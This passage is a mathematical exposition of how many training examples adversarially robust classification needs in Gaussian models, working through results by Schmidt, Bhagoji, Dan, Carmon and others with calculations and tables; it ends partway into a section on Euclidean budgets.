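The adversary in the proof uses one perturbation per class, −m for class +1 and m for class −1. The worst perturbation against a linear rule is also the same for a whole class, but the adversary needs the rule's weights to find it. The vector m depends only on the training set, so an adversary who has that set can compute m without knowing θ, the learning algorithm or the trained classifier, and can use it against every classifier trained on those examples.

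An adversarial example is transferable if it was made for one classifier and also fools others. Schmidt and colleagues note that this happens even in their simple model, across both inputs and learning methods. In the example with d = 1,000,000 and n = 2, the attack changes a typical coordinate by only about 0.07, although the budget is 0.5, and raises the sample-mean classifier's error from almost zero to about 50%. An adversary who knows the weights and uses the whole budget can raise the error to nearly 100%.

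The argument doesn't show that attacks transfer between classifiers trained on separate data. Suppose the adversary computes m from two examples, while the learner trains on two other examples from the same clouds. The two posterior means are then almost unrelated, because each is mostly noise from its own examples. By direct calculation, the attack lowers the learner's average score by less than 1%. With more examples, the two posterior means become more alike because both approach θ.

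Because the attack uses a single vector, the theorem also applies when the class mean shifts between training and testing. Suppose the adversary can't change individual inputs but can shift the class mean θ by up to ε in each coordinate after training and before the test examples are drawn. If the adversary chooses the shift −m, the test classes are centred at θ − m and −(θ − m), as they were after the original attack. The same lower bound therefore applies to the error on unperturbed inputs from the shifted classes, and a learner needs just as many examples to be safe against every small shift of this kind. The shift moves the two classes in opposite directions, so the argument doesn't cover a change that affects all inputs alike, such as a uniform increase in the brightness of every picture.

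### Why margin bounds miss the gap

The margin bound mentioned earlier concerns the hard-margin support vector machine, which chooses the linear rule that keeps the largest distance from the training examples. If the inputs have length at most ρ and lie at least a distance γ from the decision boundary, the standard error is at most of order

√((ρ/γ)²/n).

In the two-Gaussian model, ρ is of order d^(3/4). Even for the rule with weights θ, half of the examples are closer than √d to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so γ can't be larger than about √d. The ratio (ρ/γ)² is then at least of order √d, and the bound guarantees a small error only if n is large compared with √d. (Schmidt and colleagues print d^(1/4) at this point, but their own formula gives √d.)

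The margin bound gives a number of examples of the same order as robust accuracy requires, although the bound concerns standard accuracy. With d = 1,000,000 and σ² = 250, ρ is about 15,800 and γ about 1,000. Without its constant factor, the bound gives about 2.5 million examples for a standard error of 1%, whereas the sample-mean classifier reaches 0.003% with one example.

The margin bound is so loose because it has to hold for every distribution with the same ρ and γ, including those whose noise doesn't cancel. Even a tighter margin bound could not have proved the gap, because it would only give a number of examples that is enough for a learner to succeed. To show that robustness needs more data, Schmidt and colleagues also had to prove that every learner fails with fewer examples.

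## What is the exact requirement, and is the logarithm real?

The upper and lower bounds of Schmidt and colleagues differ by a factor of log d. The best possible learner could need order ε²√d examples, as the sample-mean classifier does, or as few as order ε²√d/log d.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, contains an exact formula for the best learner's average robust error under the same prior. A calculation from that formula shows that, for a fixed budget, the best learner needs order ε²√d/log d examples. The logarithm is therefore real, and the sample-mean classifier uses more examples than necessary. But the logarithm has its full effect only in dimensions far higher than those of any image.

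### Examples that the adversary can make identical

Suppose an input x of class +1 and an input x′ of class −1 differ by at most 2ε in every coordinate. The point halfway between them is then within ε of both, so the adversary can turn either input into that point. A classifier gives the point a single label, so under attack it must misclassify at least one of the two inputs.

Counting such pairs gives a lower bound on the robust error. If a dataset has five examples of each class, and three confusable pairs can be formed without using any example twice, then every classifier errs on at least three of the ten examples. If three is the largest possible number of such pairs, some classifier errs on exactly three. This is because, by the König–Egerváry theorem, the largest number of pairs that share no example equals the smallest number of examples that need removing to leave no confusable pair.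 A classifier can err on those three examples and label the neighbourhoods of the other seven correctly.

For continuous distributions the pairing becomes an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another when each move has a given cost. Here moving x to x′ costs 0 if the adversary can make the two identical and 1 if not. The total cost C is the share of the probability that even the best pairing leaves in distinguishable pairs. Theorem 1 of Bhagoji and colleagues states that, for two equally likely classes,

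**smallest possible robust error = ½(1 − C).**

The minimum is over all classifiers, and the classes need not be Gaussian. With no adversary, only identical points can be paired without penalty, and the formula reduces to the textbook expression for the smallest standard error. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, extends the lower bound to more general attacks. He notes that equality can then fail, but holds for distance-limited attacks when every two points have a midpoint, as they do under the L-infinity distance. He also contrasts these bounds with earlier ones that derived adversarial examples from a classifier's ordinary mistakes; the transport bound can be positive even when the standard error is zero.

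### The best rule for a known class mean

For two Gaussians with a known mean θ, one can find the best robust rule without searching over all pairings. The adversary can shift every input of class +1 by −z and every input of class −1 by +z, where z is a fixed vector whose entries are at most ε in absolute value. The classes are then centred at θ − z and −(θ − z), and no rule can have an error below Q(‖θ − z‖₂/σ). The adversary does best by making θ − z as short as possible. To do this, it shifts each coordinate θ_i of the centre to zero if θ_i is at most ε in absolute value, and otherwise moves it towards zero by ε.

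This attack reduces θ to its soft threshold, S_ε(θ), which moves each coordinate towards zero by ε and sets those smaller than ε in magnitude to zero. For θ = (2, 0.3, −1) and ε = 0.5, the adversary can erase (0.5, 0.3, −0.5), leaving (1.5, 0, −0.5).

So far this shows only that every rule has a robust error of at least Q(‖S_ε(θ)‖₂/σ). The linear rule with weights w = S_ε(θ) reaches this value. Wherever w_i is not zero, |θ_i| − ε equals |w_i|, and so

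⟨w, θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ = Σ |w_i|(|θ_i| − ε) = ‖w‖₂².

Putting this into the robust-error formula for linear rules gives Q(‖w‖₂/σ). The attack and the rule therefore match, so no other attack and no other rule, linear or not, can do better. This is Theorem 2 of Bhagoji and colleagues for spherical noise and an L-infinity budget. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates the general version. For noise with covariance Σ, the adversary picks the allowed z that minimises (θ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(θ − z), and the best weights are Σ⁻¹(θ − z). *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) also obtains the soft threshold as the best linear rule against an L-infinity adversary, allowing one class to be more common than the other.

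For the all-ones mean, S_ε(θ) is (1 − ε)θ, so the best robust rule has the same weights, up to scale, as the best standard one. The two rules differ when the mean has unequal coordinates. Any coordinate smaller than ε helps classify ordinary inputs but is useless under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues equate such coordinates with the "non-robust features" that other researchers had described in image data. With a Euclidean budget and spherical noise, the two rules again have the same weights up to scale, because the adversary's best attack is to shorten θ without changing its direction.

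The length of θ alone therefore doesn't determine how hard robust classification is. Dan and colleagues give an example with σ = 1, ε = 6/√d and two possible means of length 6. If all coordinates equal 6/√d, the adversary can erase the mean, and every rule has a robust error of at least one half. If one coordinate is 6 and the rest are zero, the soft threshold has length 6 − 6/√d, and in high dimension the lowest achievable robust error is about one in a billion.

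### The exact error of the best learner

A learner doesn't know θ, but under the prior N(0, I) its situation is almost the same. As in the lower-bound proof, the training set leaves it with two known Gaussians, centred at the posterior mean m and at −m, with variance s² in each coordinate. The best rule is therefore sign(⟨S_ε(m), x⟩), and its robust error is Q(‖S_ε(m)‖₂/s). Averaging over training sets gives

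**smallest average robust error = E[ Q( ‖S_ε(m)‖₂ / s ) ], with s² = σ²(σ² + n + 1)/(σ² + n),**

where the coordinates of m are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance τ² = n/(σ² + n). The lower-bound proof counted only the training sets for which S_ε(m) is zero, while the exact formula covers all of them.

Theorem 3 of Bhagoji and colleagues has a different form because they set the noise to 1, the prior variance to 1/M (they write m for M) and the budget to β. Dividing every length in the present model by σ gives M = σ² and β = ε/σ. Their theorem then says that the error is the probability that

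‖S_a(v)‖₂ ≤ t·σ/τ, with a = ε/τ and t ≥ 0,

where v is a vector of d standard normal variables and t is one more. (The printed definition omits the condition t ≥ 0, without which the probability would double.) Multiplying both sides by τ turns this into the average of Q(‖S_ε(m)‖₂/σ), which has σ where the formula above has s.

The difference arises because Appendix C of their paper assigns covariance I to a fresh input around the posterior mean, which leaves out the learner's remaining uncertainty about θ. The covariance should be (1 + 1/(M + n))·I, or s²I in the units used here. Schmidt and colleagues include this term in their proof. The correction is small when σ² is large, and it doesn't affect how the requirement grows with d.

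The caption of their Figure 3 also appears to swap two limiting cases. In the text, the 2018 lower bound comes from ignoring the noise in the fresh input but keeping the adversary, whereas the caption assigns it to the case with noise and no adversary. The formula supports the text, because removing the noise leaves the condition that no entry of v exceeds ε/τ, as in Theorem 11 of Schmidt and colleagues.

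### Which bound is right

Bhagoji and his co-authors write that their exact formula "loses this gap", meaning the factor of log d between the two 2018 bounds. An exact formula settles the question in principle, but they don't say which of the two bounds theirs agrees with. The following calculation, which is not taken from a paper, gives the answer for a fixed budget and σ² proportional to √d.

When n is much smaller than σ², each coordinate of m has a standard deviation of about √n/σ. The fraction of coordinates larger than ε is then roughly exp(−ε²σ²/(2n)), leaving out factors that change more slowly. For a low error, the surviving coordinates together have to outweigh the noise in a fresh input, which takes a number of them of order σ², and so of order √d. Setting d·exp(−ε²σ²/(2n)) equal to √d gives

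**n ≈ ε²σ²/ln d.**

As d grows, the best learner's robust error tends to one half if n stays below this value by any fixed factor, and to zero if n stays above it by a fixed factor. So the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues has the right order.

Their argument needs every coordinate of m to stay within the budget. This holds up to ε²σ²/(2 ln d) examples, by the same estimate with 1 in place of √d on the right-hand side. Allowing for the noise in fresh inputs, as Bhagoji and his co-authors do, therefore raises the lower bound by a factor of two but doesn't remove the logarithm.

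The logarithm depends on the noise level. In general, the number of survivors has to be of order σ², which gives n ≈ ε²σ²/(2 ln(d/σ²)). As σ² approaches the order of d, the logarithm shrinks to a constant, and so does the factor by which this improves on the sample-mean classifier.

### Why the sample mean needs more

The sample-mean classifier has weights proportional to m, so it uses every coordinate. With w = m, the average contribution of coordinate i to the score, after the attack, is

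|m_i|(|m_i| − ε),

which is negative whenever |m_i| is below ε. With few examples nearly all coordinates are in this position. The total over all coordinates becomes positive only when τ exceeds about 0.8ε, and for small ε this again gives the requirement n > 0.64ε²σ², with no logarithm.

The best learner gives zero weight to coordinates whose |m_i| is below ε. It is equally uncertain about every θ_i, so it is surest of the sign where |m_i| is largest. The largest of many normal variables are well above the typical size, so a few coordinates can exceed ε even when most are far below it. The learner isn't very sure of any single sign even among these few, but in high dimension there are enough of them to combine.

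The threshold ε has to apply to the posterior mean. The best learner's equivalent cut-off for the raw average z̄ of the examples is ε(1 + σ²/n), which is far above ε when data are scarce. A learner could instead substitute z̄ for θ in the formula for the best rule and threshold z̄ at ε. Dan and colleagues propose a learner of this kind, which also estimates the covariance, and prove that its error approaches the optimum as n grows. With few examples, though, the noise in z̄ is so much larger than ε that a cut-off at ε removes very little. By calculation, this learner still needs order ε²σ² examples in the setting used here.

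The table compares learners for ε = 0.5 and σ² = √d/4, with θ drawn from the prior. The entries come from the exact formulas, and those for the largest dimension are rounded.

| Dimension (d) | Largest n at which the best learner's robust error is at least 45% | Best learner: n for 1% robust error | Sample-mean classifier: n for 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 20 | 59 |
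| 100,000,000 | 46 | 112 | 507 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 360 | 735 | 4,840 |

The logarithm makes the best learner's advantage grow from a factor of two to a factor of more than six. The approximation ε²σ²/ln d is still poor at all these dimensions. For d = 10 billion, it gives 271 examples, while the best learner needs 735 for 1% error. The approximation leaves out slower-growing factors that amount to subtracting about 5 ln ln d from ln d, and this correction stays important until d is extremely large.

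The saving doesn't require a Gaussian prior. In the earlier worked example with d = 10,000 and the all-ones mean, using S_ε(m) as the weights reduces the robust error after five examples from 43% to about 4%, although the all-ones mean is far from a typical draw from the prior. In very high dimension, the rule needs a slightly higher cut-off for the all-ones mean, and the number of examples required is then again of order ε²σ²/ln d. The guarantee for the sample-mean classifier covers every θ of length √d, but these calculations don't prove that a single rule can save the logarithm for all of them.

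Dropping coordinates increases the error on ordinary inputs. After one example in the same setting, only about 100 of the 10,000 coordinates remain. The robust error falls from above 99.9% to about 46%, while the standard error rises from 0.004% to about 20%.

### A case with 3,072 coordinates

At the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, d = 3,072, the formula gives much smaller numbers. A noise variance of σ² ≈ 22.9 makes one labelled example just enough for a standard error of 1%. For large d the squared length of S_ε(m) varies little between training sets and is close to

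d·τ²·2[(1 + a²)Q(a) − a·φ(a)], with a = ε/τ,

where φ is the standard normal density. The calculated errors for ε = 0.25 are as follows.

| Examples (n) | Standard error, sample-mean classifier | Robust error, sample-mean classifier | Robust error, best learner | Coordinates the best learner uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 48% | 24% | 680 |
| 2 | 0.06% | 17% | 8% | 1,160 |
| 3 | 0.006% | 5% | 2% | 1,420 |
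| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 1,590 |

So four examples are enough for a robust error of 1% at this budget, while one is enough for a standard error of 1%. Using σ instead of s, as in Appendix C, would change the best learner's first entry only from 24.2% to 23.8%. The learner again gives up some standard accuracy for robustness, since its standard error after one example is about 4% instead of 1%.

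Larger budgets widen the gap. The best learner needs nine examples to reach 1% robust error at ε = 0.5 and about 31 at ε = 1. A budget of 1 would cancel the all-ones mean. But about a third of the coordinates drawn from the prior exceed 1 in absolute value, and a learner that knew θ could use them to reach a robust error of a few in a million.

At ε = 1 the choice of rule matters much more than at ε = 0.25. After 31 examples the sample-mean classifier has a robust error of about 67%. With unlimited data its error levels off near 1%, because it still puts weight on coordinates that the adversary can erase.

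## What do the sharp minimax rates say, and do they contradict the √d gap?

In the last example, the sample-mean classifier stopped improving at a robust error of about 1%, although a much better rule exists. Excess robust risk measures such a shortfall as a classifier's robust error minus the smallest robust error any classifier could reach on the same distribution.

Dan and colleagues found that, with n examples, the lowest achievable value of this excess is proportional to d/n, with or without an adversary. In the 2018 theorem, ordinary accuracy needs one example and robust accuracy needs order √d, far fewer than d. The two results are compatible because they describe different stages of learning.

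### The signal left after an attack

The adversary's best attack on two known Gaussians moves the class mean from θ to θ − z, as close to the origin as the budget allows. The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r is twice the distance that remains, in units of the noise. For spherical noise and an L-infinity budget,

**r = 2‖S_ε(θ)‖₂ / σ,**

where S_ε is the soft threshold from the previous section. The smallest possible robust error is Q(r/2). For noise with covariance Σ, the distance is √((θ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(θ − z)). The factor of two follows a convention in statistics, which measures from one class centre to the other. With ε = 0, r becomes the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio, 2‖θ‖₂/σ.

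The two means of length 6 in the previous section both have an ordinary ratio of 12. Under attack, r is zero for the mean spread evenly over all coordinates. For the mean concentrated in one coordinate, r is 12 − 12/√d, which is 11.88 at d = 10,000.

### Bounds from both sides

A minimax rate describes how fast the worst-case excess over a class of distributions can fall for the best possible learner. Here the class contains every pair of θ and Σ with the same r, so the result needs no prior over θ. Dan and colleagues construct a learner whose excess robust risk is at most of order

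**exp(−r²/8) · r · d/n,**

with probability approaching one as n grows. They also state that no learner can have a worst-case excess below order

**exp(−r²/8) · (1/r) · d/n.**

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of r², which changes slowly compared with the exponential. If the learner knows the covariance, the factor of r in the upper bound becomes 1/r, and the two bounds match.

The budget can be any closed, convex set of perturbations that is symmetric about the origin, such as the L-infinity box or the Euclidean ball. The learner does not need to know Σ or r. The bounds require r to stay above some fixed positive constant, because no rule does much better than guessing when r is close to zero.

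### A learner in three steps

The learner is a plug-in estimator: it puts estimates of θ and Σ into the formula for the best robust rule.

1. Average the products yx to get an estimate z̄ of the class mean, and estimate the covariance Σ̂ from how the products scatter around z̄.
2. Find the allowed perturbation ẑ that minimises (z̄ − ẑ)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹(z̄ − ẑ).
3. Use the weights w = Σ̂⁻¹(z̄ − ẑ).

The second step minimises a quadratic function over a convex set, which a computer can do efficiently. If the noise is known to be spherical and the budget is L-infinity, the procedure reduces to soft-thresholding z̄ at ε. If the noise is not known to be spherical, the procedure needs more than d examples, because otherwise Σ̂ has no inverse.

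To bound the learner's error, begin with the robust-error formula for linear rules. The best rule has robust error Q(r/2), and the learned rule has Q(r/2 − δ) for some shortfall δ. When δ is small, the difference is approximately the slope of Q times the shortfall:

excess robust risk ≈ exp(−r²/8) · δ / √(2π).

The exponential factor is therefore just the height of the normal density at r/2. It remains to show that δ is of order d/n.

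The proof multiplies δ by the length of the weights (measured in units that account for the noise) and splits the product into four terms. Two are squares with a minus sign, so they can't be positive. A third is the amount that ẑ subtracts from the score of the best rule, minus the amount that the worst perturbation subtracts, and it can't be positive either. The remaining term, half the squared error of the estimates, is the only one that can be positive. It averages d/(2n) when the covariance is known. The length of the weights is about r/2, so δ is at most about d/(rn).

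The errors appear squared because the best rule minimizes the robust error, and near a minimum, small changes in the weights have almost no effect on that error. The excess therefore falls like 1/n, even though each estimated coordinate has an error of order 1/√n. Estimating the covariance adds an error that grows with the length of the weights, which produces the larger factor r in the first bound.

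### The lower bound and a gap in its proof

The lower bound reduces robust classification to ordinary classification. An adversary can move the class mean to θ − z, so any classifier's robust error is at least its ordinary error on data with that mean. Both errors have the same minimum, Q(r/2), so the excess robust risk is at least the excess ordinary risk with the mean moved towards the origin.

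Every mean θ′ with an ordinary signal-to-noise ratio of r arises in this way. Under an L-infinity budget and spherical noise, pushing each non-zero coordinate of θ′ away from zero by ε gives a mean from which θ′ arises. Li and co-workers proved in 2017 that ordinary classification has a worst-case excess of at least order exp(−r²/8)·(1/r)·d/n, and Dan and colleagues extend this bound to robust classification.

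The comparison holds for a fixed classifier, but the proof applies it to a learner, whose classifier depends on the training data. The training examples have mean θ in the robust problem but the shorter mean θ − z in the ordinary problem, and the direction of a shorter mean is harder to estimate. Calculation shows that the robust problem can be easier. Let d = 100, σ = 1 and ‖θ‖₂ = 5, with a Euclidean budget of 4, so that θ − z has length 1. With 10,000 training examples, the sample-mean classifier has an excess robust risk of about 0.024%. For ordinary classification with a mean of length 1, its excess risk is about 0.12%, and no learner can guarantee less for all means of that length.

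The theorem still holds because its worst case is over all covariances, including those with noise so strong that the budget hardly matters. There the ordinary lower bound applies almost directly. Under an L-infinity budget, one can also repair the argument at a fixed noise level. Suppose the learner knows that every coordinate of θ exceeds ε. The best attack then subtracts the same vector (ε, …, ε) whatever θ is. A learner with examples from the shifted mean could add this vector back, so these examples are as informative as examples from the original mean. The ordinary bound for such means is still of order d/n when n is well above d.

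### A simulation where the sample mean levels off

Dan and colleagues compared their plug-in learner with the sample-mean classifier in a small simulation with d = 50, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The mean's first coordinate was 0.6, 1.1 or 2.1, and its other 49 coordinates were 0.1. The number of examples doubled at each step up to 12,800, starting from 50 in the preprint and from 100 in the published version. At n = 50 the estimated covariance has no inverse. Averaged over ten repetitions, the plug-in learner's excess robust risk kept falling towards zero, while the sample-mean classifier's levelled off above zero.

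The levels follow from the robust-error formula. With unlimited data the sample-mean classifier has weights w = θ. For a first coordinate of 1.1,

- ⟨w, θ⟩ = 1.21 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.70,
- ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × (1.1 + 4.9) = 0.60,
- ‖w‖₂ = √1.70 ≈ 1.304.

The robust error is Q(1.10/1.304) = Q(0.844), or about 19.9%. The soft threshold leaves only the first coordinate, with a value of 1, so the best rule has a robust error of Q(1), or about 15.9%. The same calculation for the other two means gives the remaining rows of the table.

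| First coordinate of θ | r | Best robust error | Sample-mean classifier, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 30.9% | 37.2% |
| 1.1 | 2 | 15.9% | 19.9% |
| 2.1 | 4 | 2.3% | 2.9% |

(The figure in the paper labels the three cases r = 0.5, 1 and 2, which is half the value under the paper's own definition.)

The difference comes from the 49 small coordinates, which the adversary can erase but the sample-mean classifier keeps using. Without an adversary, these coordinates help, reducing the ordinary error in the middle row from 13.6% to 9.6%.

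Soft-thresholding already helps with fewer examples. In the middle row, if the noise is known to be spherical, soft-thresholding has a calculated robust error of about 19% after 100 examples, compared with about 25% for the sample-mean classifier.

### A fixed error and the best error

In the worked example, d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.5 and the mean is the all-ones vector. This gives r = 20, so the best robust error is Q(10), or about 8 in 10²⁴. With n = 10 and δ = d/(rn), the approximate formula gives an excess error of about 4 in 10²¹, but the sample-mean classifier's actual robust error after ten examples is 0.4%.

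The formula fails here because it approximates the curve Q by a straight line near r/2, which is accurate only if δr/2 is small. Since δ is about d/(rn), this product is about d/(2n), so n has to be well above d. With fewer examples, the learned rule is still far from the best one, even if its error is already low.

When r is large, the excess error as a fraction of the best error is also roughly d/(2n). A learner therefore needs about 5d examples to come within 10% of the best error, with or without an adversary. For the worked example, the table compares this target with a fixed target of 1% error. The entries are calculated for the plug-in learner with known spherical noise. For ordinary classification, this learner is the sample-mean classifier.

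| Target | Examples for ordinary accuracy | Examples for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error of at most 1% | 1 | 8 |
| Error within 10% of the best possible | about 53,000 | about 53,000 |

The 2018 theorem concerns the first row, where the difference between the two columns grows like √d, up to a logarithm. The minimax rate concerns the second row, where both columns grow like d. In this example the second target has no practical meaning, because the learner would be improving a robust error that is already below one in 10²². That target matters more when r is small, as in the simulation, where even the best rule makes many mistakes.

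The √d gap can remain even when error is measured as excess over the best achievable error. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* contains a theorem showing this for a Euclidean budget. In its setting, the class mean has length of order √d, the noise per coordinate stays constant, and the adversary can cancel all but a constant part of the mean. To get within the same fixed amount of their respective best errors, ordinary prediction needs one labelled example and robust prediction needs order √d, with no logarithmic factor.

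A calculation shows how the gap arises. Let d = 10,000, σ = 1 and ‖θ‖₂ = 100, with a Euclidean budget of 99. The attack leaves only one unit of the mean, so the best rule has a robust error of Q(1), or 15.9%. Weights learned from n examples point slightly away from θ, which reduces the useful part of the mean from 100 to about 100 − 50/n. The robust error is below one half only if this loss is less than one unit, which requires at least 50 examples, or √d/2. With 500 examples the robust error is about 18%. In ordinary classification, losing one unit out of 100 is harmless, and the error is practically zero after one example.

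Other work covers sample sizes from √d to d and beyond. According to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026), Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi derived the exact limiting accuracies of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data when n and d grow in proportion.

### How much slower is the robust rate?

Although both rates are proportional to d/n, their exponential factors differ. Write r₀ for the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio. For the same θ and n, the robust rate is larger than the ordinary one by a factor of about

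exp((r₀² − r²)/8).

The adversary can only reduce the signal, so r is at most r₀ and the factor is at least one. Dan and colleagues reverse the two terms in the logarithm of this ratio (equation (7) in the preprint, equation (8) in the published version), which would make the robust rate the faster one. The next sentence in their paper and the final formula in their appendix have the correct direction.

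With σ = 1 and a Euclidean budget ε smaller than ‖θ‖₂, the factor becomes exp(ε‖θ‖₂ − ε²/2). Their Proposition 5.1 distinguishes three cases:

- If ε is at most of order 1/‖θ‖₂, the robust rate is slower by at most a constant factor.
- If ‖θ‖₂ is at least of order log d and ε at least of order log d/‖θ‖₂, it can be slower by a power of d.
- If ‖θ‖₂ is at least of order √d and ε at least of order d/‖θ‖₂, it can be slower by a factor exponential in d.

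For ‖θ‖₂ = 5, the factor is 2.7 with a budget of 0.2, 90 with a budget of 1, and about 3,000 with a budget of 2. With d = 100, the sample-mean classifier needs about 1,500 examples to reach an excess ordinary risk of one in 100 million, and about 130,000 to reach the same excess robust risk under a budget of 1.

These factors overstate how much harder it is to learn the robust rule. They mostly reflect how much the adversary raises the smallest possible error. In the example, a budget of 1 raises it from Q(5) to Q(4), a factor of 110. An excess error of one in 100 million is about 3.5% of the best ordinary error but only 0.03% of the best robust error, so it is a much stricter target for the robust learner. If both learners aim to be within 10% of their own best error, the factor of 90 disappears, and both need on the order of d examples.

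### Unequal classes

The results so far assume that both classes are equally common. Dobriban and colleagues derive optimal robust rules for two and three Gaussian classes of any relative size, and prove that the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy grows as the classes become more imbalanced. For two classes, *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) adapts Dan and co-workers' proof to show that a linear rule with an added constant is still optimal among all rules.

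The constant can create a trade-off between ordinary and robust error even when the best weights are the same with and without an adversary. Suppose σ = 1 and ‖θ‖₂ = 2, with a Euclidean budget of 1. If the classes are equally common, one rule minimises both errors, with an ordinary error of 2.3% and a robust error of 15.9%. If 90% of the examples belong to class +1, a direct calculation shows that the rule with the lowest ordinary error is different from the rule with the lowest robust error.

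| Rule | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best for ordinary error | 1.2% | 8.7% |
| Best for robust error | 1.9% | 7.0% |

The attack leaves less evidence in each input, so the robust rule relies more on the fact that most examples belong to class +1. It places its boundary twice as far from the origin, among the examples of the rarer class. Under attack, it misclassifies about 54% of the rare examples, compared with 33% for the ordinary rule, but its overall error is lower because it makes fewer mistakes on the common ones.

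### Learning from examples in a prompt

A 1/n rate also appears when a pretrained model learns a new Gaussian task in context, without changing its parameters. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it labels a new point using n labelled examples in its input. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* studies a simplified transformer with linear attention. Each task randomly rotates a shared class mean and covariance. The attacker can perturb only the point to be labelled, within a Euclidean budget.

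If the network has enough layers and trains on T such tasks with perturbed points, its excess robust risk on a new task is at most of order

1/√T + 1/n.

The first term comes from learning from a limited number of tasks, and more examples in the prompt don't reduce it. The constants may depend on d, so this bound doesn't show how the number of examples has to grow with the dimension, but the √d theorem for the same family of tasks does.

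Pretraining without perturbations can leave a fixed excess robust error no matter how many tasks and examples there are. This happens when the mean has components along directions with different amounts of noise. The best ordinary weights are then Σ⁻¹θ, up to rotation, while the best robust weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹θ for some positive τ that increases with the perturbation budget. In a simulation with d = 100, a ten-layer network trained on perturbed points came very close to the best robust error, while the same network trained on unperturbed points stayed far above it.

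### Without Gaussians

Zhang and colleagues don't assume any particular shape for the classes. They require that the probability of a label changes smoothly with the input, with a smoothness exponent β, and that few inputs are nearly ambiguous. More precisely, the share of inputs whose label probability is within t of one half is at most a constant times t^α. Inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube, and the budget ε is Euclidean. If the smoothness is the same in every direction and αβ is less than 1, the minimax rate is

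**n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).**

The first term is the known rate for ordinary classification. The second doesn't shrink with n because excess error is measured from the best ordinary error, not the best robust error, so it includes the damage an attack does even when the learner knows the distribution. With α = 0.5, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is about 0.03. In ten dimensions, the first term falls to that level only at about 10¹² examples, ignoring constants.

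The attack term comes from small regions where the correct label differs from that of their surroundings. A classifier that ignores such a region of width h makes ordinary mistakes there, which add error of order h^(β+1). If it gives the region its own label, it creates a boundary that the adversary can push nearby inputs across, which adds error of order ε. The two errors are equal when h is about ε^(1/(β+1)), which is 0.1 in the example, or ten times ε. A robust learner should therefore smooth over such regions up to about this width, even though it is much larger than the perturbations.

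The attack would do less harm if the adversary had to choose the perturbations without seeing the learned classifier. In 2021, Xing and co-workers found a term of order ε^(β(1+α)) for one such attack, which depends only on the true label probabilities. With the same α, β and ε, this term is 0.001 instead of 0.03.

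## Which assumptions of the model produce the gap?

The 2018 result assumes equally common classes, a particular noise level, an L-infinity budget, a learner with almost no prior knowledge of the class mean, and Gaussian noise. The first assumption matters least. Carmon and colleagues note that if one class is more common than the other, the guarantees for the sample-mean classifier still hold, while the lower bound on the robust error changes from ½(1 − 1/d) to p(1 − 1/d), where p is the share of the rarer class. A classifier with that error is still close to useless, because always predicting the more common class also gives a robust error of p.

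### The noise level

Schmidt and colleagues chose σ of order d^(1/4) so that one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. To see what happens with more noise, start with the sample-mean classifier. After n examples its weights have a length of about √(d(1 + σ²/n)), so the average score of a new input, measured in standard deviations of the score, is about

d / (σ√(d(1 + σ²/n))) = 1/√(σ²/d + σ⁴/(nd)).

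Now set σ² = √(n₀d), as Carmon and colleagues do. The expression becomes

1/√(√(n₀/d) + n₀/n),

which is their Lemma 1 without its correction terms. If d is much larger than n₀ and n, the first term under the root is negligible and the average score is about √(n/n₀) standard deviations above zero. With n₀ examples the standard error is therefore about Q(1), or 16%, and an error of 1% takes about 5.4n₀ examples.

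As long as noise dominates the weights, withstanding an L-infinity attack still takes about 0.64ε²σ² examples. Up to a constant, the ratio of the robust to the ordinary requirement is therefore

**ε²σ²/n₀ = ε²√(d/n₀).**

This ratio equals k², where k = ε√d/σ is the largest drop in score the adversary can cause, measured in standard deviations. The ratio falls to about one when n₀ reaches ε⁴d. At that noise level, even the strongest attack moves a score by only one standard deviation, so a learner with enough examples to overcome the noise needs few more to overcome the attack. Carmon and colleagues place the gap in the regime where d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴.

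The table gives calculated figures for the sample-mean classifier with d = 100 million, ε = 0.1 and the all-ones mean, so ε⁴d is 10,000.

| n₀ | Strongest attack (k) | Examples for 1% standard error | Examples for 1% robust error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 108 | 18 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 545 | 2,410 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 57,000 | 108,000 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 653,000 | 1,020,000 | 1.6 |

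With still more noise the ratio rises again, to about 1.8 at n₀ = 1,000,000, but for a different reason. A robust error of 1% is then close to the best that any rule can achieve, so the target becomes hard to reach.

These ratios are for one classifier. The lower bound for all learners has an extra factor of 8 ln d in the denominator, and at this dimension it doesn't prove a gap even in the first row. The exact formula for the best learner, with θ drawn from the prior, gives 65 examples in that row instead of 108.

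The gap also closes when the noise is much smaller. Schmidt and colleagues name this as one way to avoid their lower bound, since real image data may have much less noise than their model assumes.

### A Euclidean budget

Schmidt and colleagues prove their lower bound only for L-infinity budgets and leave other kinds of perturbation to future work. The following calculation, which is not taken from a paper, shows that their argument about the posterior mean m also works for a Euclidean budget.

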